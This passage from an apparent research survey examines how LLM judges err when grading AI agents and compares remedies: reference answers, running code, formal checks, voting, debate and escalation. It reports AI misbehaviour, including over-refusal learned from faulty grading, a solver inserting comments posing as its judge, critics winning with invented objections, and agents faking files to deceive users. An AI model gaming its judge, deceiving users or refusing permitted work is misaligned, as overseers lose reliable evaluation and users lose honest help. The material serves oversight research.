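Part of the problem is the strict threshold itself. If a share ρ of the answers are right and a judge accepts only a share *a* of all answers, it must reject at least

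1 − a/ρ

of the right ones, however much it knows. Llama's answers were right about 83% of the time, so a judge that accepts 35% has to reject at least 58% of the right answers. Even a judge with the correct answers in front of it caused losses at this setting, and Llama then refused about 73% of the former capitals that it knew.

With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge at its usual threshold, the models refused none of them. A stronger judge can clearly help, but Sonnet 5.5 differs from the tightened judges in both capability and strictness, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability.

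Yue and Vance also trained the models with no judge and no answer key. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, that answer earned the reward. Otherwise, only "I don't know" did. Averaged over six combinations of model and dataset, this method came within 0.2 points of training with the answer key on a 100-point scale. It also kept about nine in ten of the former capitals.

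The vote works only if agreement is a good sign of correctness. For Qwen on one dataset, answers with 20 to 25 votes were right only 47% of the time, and the trained model scored 3.4 points below one trained on the answer key. Setting the cutoff properly requires some labelled questions.

Grading against an answer key can also train the wrong behavior. On one dataset, 37% to 39% of right answers were marked wrong because their wording did not match the key. These errors occurred across all kinds of questions, and the models learned to refuse in general. In four of six runs, Qwen ended up answering "I don't know" to every question.

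### From small models to large agents

Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and answers that were short or easy to check. Zhou used models with up to 14 billion, and only Wang and colleagues trained an agent that took actions. The exact rates are therefore unlikely to hold for a large coding agent.

Three results hold at any size because they follow from arithmetic: inflation is limited, a strict judge must reject some correct work, and rewards on hard tasks carry more weight under GRPO.

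A large agent could find a judge's flaws more slowly or more quickly than a small one. It may make fewer crude errors, which would leave fewer for training to reward. But Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' incorrect work has fewer visible faults and passes judges more often, so the errors a large agent still makes may be rewarded more often. Neither Wang's models nor those of Lyu and colleagues were large enough to test this.

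The lost category may not carry over to agents in the same form, because Yue and Vance gave their models half a point for declining to answer, and many agents don't have that option. If a judge rejected every attempt at some kind of task, the agent would learn nothing from them. But if it accepted only attempts that included a needless safeguard, the agent would learn to add it.

The effect also requires false rejections to cluster on recognisable kinds of work. Yue and Vance found no such clusters in judges' verdicts on answers to harmless open-ended requests, so they did not train any models on that task. False rejections by judges of code and agents may cluster more. These judges' security warnings often follow familiar surface patterns, and GPT-6 Sol repeatedly cited a single procedural rule when it rejected successful customer-service conversations. An agent could learn to avoid whatever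 triggers either pattern, even when the work is right.

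## Giving a weak judge something to check against

A judge that sees only a task and the finished work has to decide whether the work looks right, and judges accept more wrong work when it comes from a stronger agent. Several remedies replace that decision with a narrower check a weaker model can do, such as comparing an answer with a known solution or running a program on a test. The judge then needs less ability, but its verdicts depend on the quality of the solution or test.

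### Correct answers

Krumdick and colleagues had their five judges mark answers with no reference answer, with one the judge had written, and with one a person had written. The table gives each judge's agreement with the human graders on all questions, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | No reference | Judge's own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
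| Phi-4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

With human-written references, Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the graders more than GPT-4o did with no reference or with one it had written itself. When both models had human-written references, GPT-4o still agreed with the graders slightly more, but its lead shrank from 0.23 to 0.05.

A reference answer written by the judge itself helps least on questions the judge gets wrong, where it most needs help. On questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, its kappa as a judge was 0.16 without a reference, 0.13 with a reference it wrote itself and 0.81 with one written by a human.

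The design of the experiment probably accounts for part of the improvement. The human graders worked from the same references and were told to treat them as correct. The results therefore measure how well a judge applies an answer key, not how well it would handle a correct answer missing from the key. An answer key also does not prevent every false acceptance. Some of the judges Lyu and colleagues used in training had the correct answer and still accepted a lone "{".

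The main drawback of references is the expert time they take, about an hour for each finance question and its reference. A benchmark can reuse each reference across many runs. *APEX-Agents* collected 64 runs per task, so an hour per reference would come to about a minute per run.

### When the answer key is wrong

The study's 40 mathematics and reasoning questions came from MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, and 15 of the published reference answers were faulty. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The published reference answer omits a minus sign and gives 0 instead of 3. A judge that relies on it will reject every correct answer.

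Krumdick and colleagues tested the effect by editing the human references to reach a wrong conclusion in the same style. Judges given these references accepted few wrong answers but rejected a very large share of the right ones. References taken from unrelated questions did not cause this, so a plausible wrong reference does more harm than an irrelevant one or none at all.

GPT-4o sometimes overruled a wrong reference, even though its prompt said that the reference was always correct. In one case, the reference had the definitions of two retirement products swapped, and GPT-4o pointed out the mistake and accepted the right answer. Several such cases appeared, but only with GPT-4o. A weaker judge may therefore depend more on the reference being right, though a few examples from one model are weak evidence.

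### Solutions and marking guidelines

Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) extend the idea in *Graders Should Cheat* by giving the grader "privileged information" that the judged model does not see, such as a correct solution or guidelines for marking a particular problem. They report that this lets weaker models rate the work of stronger ones, and that their graders came close to human experts on Olympiad mathematics.

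*Graders Should Cheat* also compares models with individual people on Vibe-Eval, a set of open-ended questions about images, by how closely their ratings match the average rating from five people. With privileged information, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro both matched that average more closely than individual people did, and the information helped Pro most on the hard questions. Beating individual people is a modest result, because one person's ratings are noisier than an average. People rated better with the information too, but improved less than the models.

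Someone still has to write the guidelines for each problem. A developer can also use these guidelines to make easier versions of problems that nearly every model fails, which reveals differences between the models.

### Running the program and its repair

A judge's verdict on code can be checked by running the code. Judges that had to explain their verdicts and repair the code rejected many correct programs, and Jin and Chen designed a Fix-guided Verification Filter that uses those repairs as evidence. When a judge rejects a program and offers a repair, the filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement.

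| Original program | Judge's repair | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accept |
| Passes | Fails | Accept |
| Fails | Passes | Reject |
| Fails | Fails | Judge tries again, up to twice, with the failed tests in view; otherwise the rejection stands |

Suppose a judge rejects the correct `sum_even` program and changes `n + 1` to `n + 2`, which gives a wrong sum when `n` is odd. The original passes and the repair fails, so the filter accepts the original.

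The table shows the average error rates of the five judges with the prompt that asks for an explanation and a repair.

| Benchmark | False rejection: before | False rejection: after | False acceptance: before | False acceptance: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% | 24.0% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

False rejections fell by more than half on every benchmark, and false acceptances rose by at most 2 percentage points on average. Some of that rise may be noise. The filter can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it can't have caused the drop in Gemini's false-acceptance rate on HumanEval from 7.8% to 6.4%. Gemini's verdicts must have varied between the two sets of runs.

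For GPT-4o, the filter mostly undid the damage from asking for a repair. With the filter, GPT-4o rejected 23.2% of correct HumanEval programs and accepted 1.8% of buggy ones, compared with 26.2% and 2.4% when it only had to answer yes or no. Weaker judges gained more. Llama 3.1 8B's Youden index on HumanEval rose from about 0.26 with the yes-or-no prompt to about 0.66 with the filter, close to GPT-4o's 0.71 with the yes-or-no prompt. However, Llama had help from GPT-4o, which wrote the extra tests.

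The experiment also had unusually good tests. Nearly all of the correct programs should pass HumanEval's own tests and most of the buggy ones should fail, so a developer who had those tests would hardly need a judge. The filter would be most useful for code whose tests cover only part of the requirement, which is a harder case than HumanEval.

### Rules that a solver can check

Agents' work often has no test suite, but a user's request may contain conditions that a program can check. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, split the work between a language model and a solver:

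1. The language model breaks the request into small facts that determine whether the run met it.
2. A program reads facts such as prices directly from the tool results. The model works out the remaining facts, looking only at the relevant part of the run for each.
3. The model writes the conditions in Dafny, a programming language designed for machine-checked proofs.
4. Z3, an automatic solver, determines whether the facts satisfy all the conditions.

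In the paper's example, a user asks an agent for a trip to Paris that costs at most $800. If the agent books a flight, the hotel stay must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay from 15 March. The $750 total is within budget, but the hotel stay starts a day before the flight lands, so the run fails. A judge reading the whole run might overlook the mismatch.

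Zhou, Sheng and colleagues then tested weak judges on strong agents directly. They used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters as both judges and agents, in all 16 combinations. Each judge had to distinguish 200 honest runs from 200 in which the agent had deceived the user, for example by faking a file.

Without formal checks, the judges' accuracy fell from 78–85% on the smallest agents to 62–71% on the largest. With the checks, accuracy stayed between 91% and 96%, and the 7-billion-parameter judge was over 90% accurate when judging the 72-billion-parameter agents. Claude Opus 4.5 was 94.2% accurate on those agents with the same method, so the judge's strength made little difference.

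The advantage was smaller on other kinds of task. The table averages the results over seven agents, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge.

| What the judge had to detect | Ordinary judge | Judge that writes Python checks | Formal checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |
| Unsafe actions | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| Broken conditions in everyday requests | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |

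The lead over Python more likely comes from splitting the request into small facts and ignoring the agent's own account of its work than from mathematical proof, which the paper credits. Proof matters when a rule has to hold for every possible input, but the facts of a finished run are fixed, and Python can establish that 750 is less than 800 as well as Z3 can.

The reference labels are another weakness. They came from a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, each judging every run three times, so "accuracy" means agreement with three frontier models. Claude Opus 4.5 cast a third of those votes, but as an ordinary judge it agreed with the majority on only about 60% to 66% of runs. When voting, the models may have had a better prompt or more of the run to read, in which case the comparison understates what an ordinary judge can do.

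Formal checks also give the agent precise feedback. When Claude Opus 4.5 received the conditions it had broken and tried again, its safety score rose from 70.7% to 99.8% over three rounds, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose only from 30.8% to 49.4%. But an agent that receives the exact conditions could learn to satisfy their wording without doing what the user wanted.

### Checking each step of a procedure

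A judge that reads a whole run can check it against a written procedure. When Mohammadi's 14-billion-parameter judge was given the refund desk's procedure to check each step against, it caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and flagged none of the 100 clean runs.

A later experiment separated the effect of seeing the steps from the effect of the instruction. The table gives the judge's paired discrimination on the same 200 faults.

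| | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Saw only the request and reply | 0 | About 0 |
| Saw every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Telling the judge to check each step didn't help unless it could see the steps. A judge that could see them but only had to assess the reply caught all 100 refunds that the agent had made without the eligibility check or for the wrong amount, but only 32 of 50 invented product codes and 6 of 50 wrong lookups. When told to check each step, it caught the rest.

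With this remedy, the judge took about 10 seconds per run on one workstation, and nobody had to write an answer for each case. The judge accepted all 100 clean runs, but that result is consistent with a false-rejection rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, if one run in 20 were faulty, nearly half of the judge's warnings would be wrong.

The instruction did not work for every judge or every fault. The smaller Llama judge flagged almost every run, and the larger judge rarely checked the final reply.

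### Tasks with no answer key

Reference answers suit benchmarks better than everyday use, because people usually give an agent a task when they do not have the answer. Many tasks also have several good answers. A correct patch can look different from the one the maintainers wrote, and a judge that compares the two too literally will reject it.

A judge can write its own reference, but GPT-4o's results suggest that this adds nothing on questions the judge cannot answer. A stronger model could write the reference once for a weaker judge to use many times, but the stronger model's mistakes could produce plausible wrong references, which do the most harm.

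Another option is to make the judge's objections checkable. Jin and Chen suggest requiring a judge to quote the requirement that the code breaks and give an input on which it fails. A judge that claimed `sum_even` leaves out *n* would have to give a specific number and the correct result, and running the program on that number would show that the claim is false. Solving one small case is easier than assessing the whole program. However, Jin and Chen did not test this proposal, and it would not catch faults that the judge never suspects.

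### Incomplete tests

A program that passes its tests can still be wrong in cases the tests do not cover. Jin and Chen attribute the extra false acceptances on QuixBugs partly to its shallow tests, which the tests GPT-4o added could not fully make up for.

This problem is worse with strong agents. In Iyengar's data, their wrong programs passed HumanEval's simpler tests more often than weaker agents' wrong programs did. A fixed test suite therefore becomes a weaker check as agents improve, and someone has to keep adding harder tests.

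The filter also targets the less common error in Li's study of coding agents, where judges accepted wrong patches more often than they rejected correct ones. It runs only after a rejection, so it cannot catch a wrong patch that the judge has accepted. Running the tests on every patch would catch some of those.

### Requirements that are hard to state exactly

A solver can prove only that a run satisfies the conditions as written. In the Paris example, the user wanted to check in on the day of arrival, but the formal condition only requires check-in on or after that day. A hotel booked from 20 March would satisfy the condition and leave the traveller without a room for four nights. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues found that the method's remaining errors came mainly from mistranslating requirements in this way and from misreading facts in the run. These errors may explain why the formal checks helped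 least with everyday requests, which often leave conditions unstated.

A stricter rule can cause false rejections instead of missed errors. Mohammadi's rule-based checker missed all 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the refund policy. A new rule that required the agent to call the tools in a fixed order caught all 50. But when a language model acted as the agent, the new rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original checker passed.

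The judge with the written procedure flagged only 4 of those 47 runs, all of which repeated a tool call. Unlike a fixed sequence, it could tolerate harmless differences in how the agent worked. But it was less reliable on real faults and missed about half of the early stops that the original checker had flagged.

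## Using several judges, debate or a stronger second judge

When a task has no answer key, test suite or written procedure to check work against, a developer can add more models, such as several judges that vote, a critic that argues against the agent's work, or a stronger judge for difficult cases. An extra model helps only if it detects errors that the first judge misses.

### When a majority vote helps

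Suppose three judges each accept 40% of wrong work, and a piece of work passes if at least two of them accept it. If their errors are independent, the share of wrong work that passes is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

or about 35%. If all three judges accept the same 40%, the majority also accepts 40%, and the two extra judges add nothing.

When independent judges each accept more than half of the wrong work, a majority vote accepts even more of it. GPT-5 mini accepted a median of 66% of coding agents' wrong patches, and a majority vote of three independent judges with that rate would accept 73%. Requiring all three to accept a patch would lower false acceptance to 29%. But if each judge also rejected 13% of correct patches, as GPT-5 mini did, this rule would reject 34% of them.

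Real judges are far from independent because, as Kim and colleagues found, models often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the effect on a panel of nine models from seven companies. The models labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets, mostly by deciding whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people.

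If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, *k* judges are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent votes. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. With the same correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 1/φ, or 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7% of items in the three datasets, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2%. However, a developer may not know in advance which judge is best. The datasets also deliberately included items that people disagree about. On those items, the judges' "shared errors" may partly come from reading an ambiguous sentence the same way.

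*SynthAVE* (2026), which validates labels for online shopping data, found that a panel of 21 judge configurations beat every individual judge, even though it estimates that the panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from another family helps more than giving an existing judge a new prompt.

### Letting a minority reject

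Most of the 14 judges in Jain and colleagues' study accepted nearly all the feedback, so majority voting let nearly all of it through. The researchers therefore tried a minority veto, which rejects a piece of feedback if at least 4 judges call it invalid.

Each method estimated the share of a model's feedback that was valid. The reported error is the largest gap between that estimate and the experts' figure for any of six models.

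| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 points |
| Majority vote, with missing verdicts | 14.8 points |
| Majority vote, after repairing the data | 4.8 points |
| Veto by 4 of 14 judges, after repairing the data | 2.8 points |
| Regression, fitted to five labelled models | 1.2 points |

Missing or malformed verdicts caused much of the majority vote's original error, so the fair comparison between voting rules is 4.8 with 2.8. Guessing that each model would match the average of the other five would have been wrong by at most 7 points.

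The veto was much better at estimating totals than at catching individual errors. It caught 30.9% of invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for the majority, so it accepted about 69%. Its estimates were close partly because its two kinds of error cancelled out. In 100 typical pieces of feedback, it would wrongly accept about five and wrongly reject about four. With the same error rates, it would estimate a success rate of 85% for an agent that was right 60% of the time. Jain and colleagues also needed labelled data to choose the threshold of four.

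The regression fits the earlier equation, which links the judged success rate to the true one, to all 196 combinations of 14 judges and 14 models at once. The labelled models help determine each judge's error rates. AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, the project's page at the National University of Singapore, reports that the regression beat every voting method even with one labelled model. Labelling five models took about 200 hours.

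The method assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model. This may have been roughly true for these six models, whose feedback was 87% to 95% valid. It was clearly false for Li's coding agents, and reusing error rates from one version made nearly every comparison worse.

### Why repeated checks stop helping

A developer might instead run several checks in sequence and accept only work that passes all of them. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyses what happens when the checks tend to miss the same errors.

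Let α be the chance that a check accepts a particular wrong answer. If α were 0.3 for every wrong answer, 0.3^k of them would survive *k* checks. If α varies between answers but still averages 0.3, the surviving share is the average of α^k, which is larger than 0.3^k when there is more than one check. The first checks remove the errors that are easy to catch, so the errors left for later checks are mostly ones that fool the judge.

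In one of Han's examples, half of the answers are right, and each check accepts every right answer and 30% of the wrong ones. If the checks were independent, 99.8% of accepted answers would be right after five rounds. If two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, only 95.3% are right, so the share of accepted answers that are wrong is about 20 times as high as with independent checks. Han calculated these figures from a model and did not measure real judges.

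More checks can make the accepted answers less reliable. Suppose there are 100 right and 100 wrong answers. Each check accepts each right answer 90% of the time. It always accepts 20 of the wrong answers and accepts each of the other 80 12.5% of the time.

| Checks passed | Right answers left | Wrong answers left | Share right | Share right if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 30 | 75% | 75% |
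| 2 | 81 | 21 | 79% | 90% |
| 5 | 59 | 20 | 75% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 35 | 20 | 64% | Nearly 100% |

After the second check, almost all the remaining errors are ones the judge consistently misses, so further checks mainly discard right answers. Han recommends changing the model family or the source of evidence, for example by running a tool, instead of adding similar checks. A developer can measure the correlation between the checks' mistakes by running a check twice on answers known to be wrong. These answers should contain errors the agent itself made, because the judge may catch artificial ones more easily.

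### Why combining judges worked for customer service but not for code

Li combined judges in two of the settings described earlier. In customer service, GPT-6 Sol favoured GPT-4o, while the other three judges exaggerated Claude's lead. When Li required three of the four judges to accept a conversation, these errors largely cancelled out. The error in the comparison between the two agents fell from a single-judge average of about 7 points to 2.7 on airline tasks, and from about 11 to 0.5 on retail tasks.

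The voting rule mattered because the judges split two to two on 27% of the conversations. Counting those ties as acceptances exaggerated the retail difference by 8.3 points. Li tried these rules after seeing the single judges' results, so a developer could not count on picking the best rule in advance.

For code, all three judges erred in the same direction, accepting more of the stronger agents' failures. Across the 20 upgrades, a majority vote had an average error of 4.3 points, compared with 3.8 for single judges. Averaging the judges' stated probabilities reduced the average error to 3.0 points, but the errors still differed between versions. Voting also didn't help in training when five strict judges all rejected the same correct answers about former capitals.

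Another approach is to choose judges separately for each piece of work. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, trained a small classifier for each of ten judges. Each classifier used features such as length and topic to predict whether its judge's score would be close to a human expert's. The system then gave more weight to the judges whose scores were most likely to be close, according to the classifiers.

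On one task, checking whether retrieved documents supported the answers, the system's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.63 for the best single judge and 0.58 for a plain average of all ten judges. A fixed weighted average reached 0.65, so choosing judges case by case added only 0.03. The method needs human labels and carried over only partly to new subject areas. It has been tried on summaries and short answers but not on agents' runs.

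### Consultancy and debate

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. If refuting a false claim is easier than defending it, as proponents hope, a weak judge can rely on a strong critic to point out errors. In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both without training any models. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of equal or lower ability judged. The nine tasks had 128 questions each, and every question had one right and one wrong answer.

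Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every task, but consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge that answers the question alone is a harder baseline. Debate improved on it when only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. When the judge and debaters had the same information, as in mathematics and logic, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

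The researchers also let the consultant choose which answer to argue for, which is closer to how an agent presents its work. The judge was just as likely to believe the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right, so a judge like this would reward an agent's mistakes as readily as its successes. When a second model argued against the chosen answer, the judge rejected wrong answers much more often, though it also rejected slightly more right ones.

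### Training with a critic

In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues used debate during training. A model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved competition mathematics problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the solutions. In the debate condition, the same model that solved the problems also acted as a critic. The critic's reward was 1 − *r*, where *r* was the solver's reward, so the critic gained whenever the judge rejected a solution.

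With the judge alone, rewards rose while accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert comments that posed as the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments.

With debate, the judge's verdicts remained about as closely related to correctness as before, and accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% with the judge alone and 77.3% with an answer key as the reward. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key.

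The researchers then made the judge weaker by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Debate still helped, and it helped more when the solver could answer the critic. This extra round brought accuracy close to that of ordinary debate with the stronger judge. But the critic often invented quotations and errors, so the better results did not come from an honest exchange.

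Critics can exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because its reward favoured objecting. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues cite, the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with false objections.

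In preliminary tests, a judge assisted by a critic that had not trained alongside the solver did no better than the judge alone, so adding an off-the-shelf critic may not help. The capability gap was also modest.

### Asking the models to resolve their disagreement

Debate rewards persuasion, which a weak judge may mistake for truth. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two strong models work together instead. In each of up to five rounds, the models identified the point their disagreement depended on, and either could adopt the other's answer. The judge then read the exchange.

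The test used 620 expert-level questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly. The judges were GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B.

| What the judge saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| An attempt to resolve the disagreement | 62.1% |

Choosing between the two models' answers at random would be right 50% of the time, so the debates did not usefully help these judges choose. Resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, dataset and model pair. Its advantage was largest for the weakest judges, and stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

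But the two models nearly always reached agreement, and the judge, GPT-4o mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. When the models agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge almost never rejected it. Always using the answer of the more accurate model in each pair would have given 64.6%, slightly better than the full procedure, though a developer would need labelled data to know which model that was. The method also assumes that both models are trying to find the right answer.

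### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Using a strong judge for every verdict is expensive. In escalation, a cheaper judge decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a stronger judge or a person. Kohli describes one such method, Trust-or-Escalate, which uses a single model's confidence to decide which cases need human review.

If the first judge escalates only the cases it is unsure about, its confident mistakes never reach the second judge. Suppose the first judge confidently accepts 40 of 100 wrong patches, confidently rejects 20 and sends the other 40 to the second judge. Even if the second judge were perfect, 40 wrong patches would be accepted. If it accepted 40% of the patches it received, the total would rise to 56. If stronger agents' errors look more convincing, the first judge will probably accept more of them with confidence, and escalation will catch fewer.

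A judge's stated confidence can be misleading, as when Mohammadi's judge confidently passed a run with an invented cancellation. Disagreement between judges can also help identify verdicts that may be wrong, but it misses the errors that all the judges share. On Kohli's main dataset, all nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. Sending the other 681 items to a perfect reviewer would raise accuracy from 72% to 97%, but the reviewer would have to check over two thirds of the dataset.

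If the first judge escalates only one kind of verdict, the second judge cannot correct errors in the other kind. Claude Code's permission gate, for example, escalates only the actions that its first pass flags, so the second pass cannot catch a danger that the first pass missed.

The second judge also has to be better at judging the particular task. GPT-6 Sol was a better judge than GPT-5 mini on patches but not on customer-service conversations. Checking a random sample of the confident verdicts would show how many errors are missed when only uncertain cases are reviewed.

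### Fine-tuned judges become outdated

Developers can also train a small model to judge, but its training examples come from the agents available at the time. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well such judges handle newer models' work in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*. They used three training methods to teach three models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, to choose the correct one of two answers to a mathematics problem. One set of answers came from older or smaller models that solved about 25% of the problems, and the other came from newer or larger models that solved about 45%.

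All nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers were less accurate on the stronger models' answers. Part of this drop may be because stronger models' mistakes are harder for any judge to notice. Retraining on the stronger models' answers improved every judge, by up to 7.6 percentage points for the largest. This improvement shows how much of the drop was due to outdated examples.

Retrained judges did nearly as well on the older answers as before, and sometimes better. For two of the three models, training an existing judge further on new answers worked about as well as training a new one from scratch. But each update needs labelled answers from the new models. An answer key makes labelling easy in mathematics, but labelling agents' runs may require experts.

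### Which remedy helps with which error

The table includes the remedies from earlier sections.

| Remedy | Error it reduced | Evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written reference answer | Wrong verdicts on questions the judge cannot answer | Krumdick and colleagues | A wrong reference causes false rejections |
| Running the code and the judge's repair | False rejection of correct programs | Jin and Chen | Does not check programs the judge accepts |
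| Formal checks | Missed deception by stronger agents | Zhou, Sheng and colleagues | The conditions may not match the request |
| Checking each step against a procedure | Missed faults during a run | Mohammadi | Invented claims in the final reply still pass |
| Paired audit | Wrong comparisons between versions | Li | Each new version needs labels |
| Combining judges | Wrong comparison of customer-service agents | Li | Little benefit when judges share a bias, as with code |
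| Minority veto | False acceptance, slightly | Jain and colleagues | Most invalid work still passes |
| Debate during training | Judge exploitation | Kenton and colleagues | Tested on mathematics, with a modest gap |
| Resolving disagreements | Weak judges' wrong choices between two answers | Jiang and colleagues | The judge accepts almost any agreed answer |
| Escalation | Errors on which judges disagree | Calculated from Kohli's data | Confident errors escape |
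| Retraining the judge | Errors on newer models' answers | Singh and colleagues | Needs new labelled examples |
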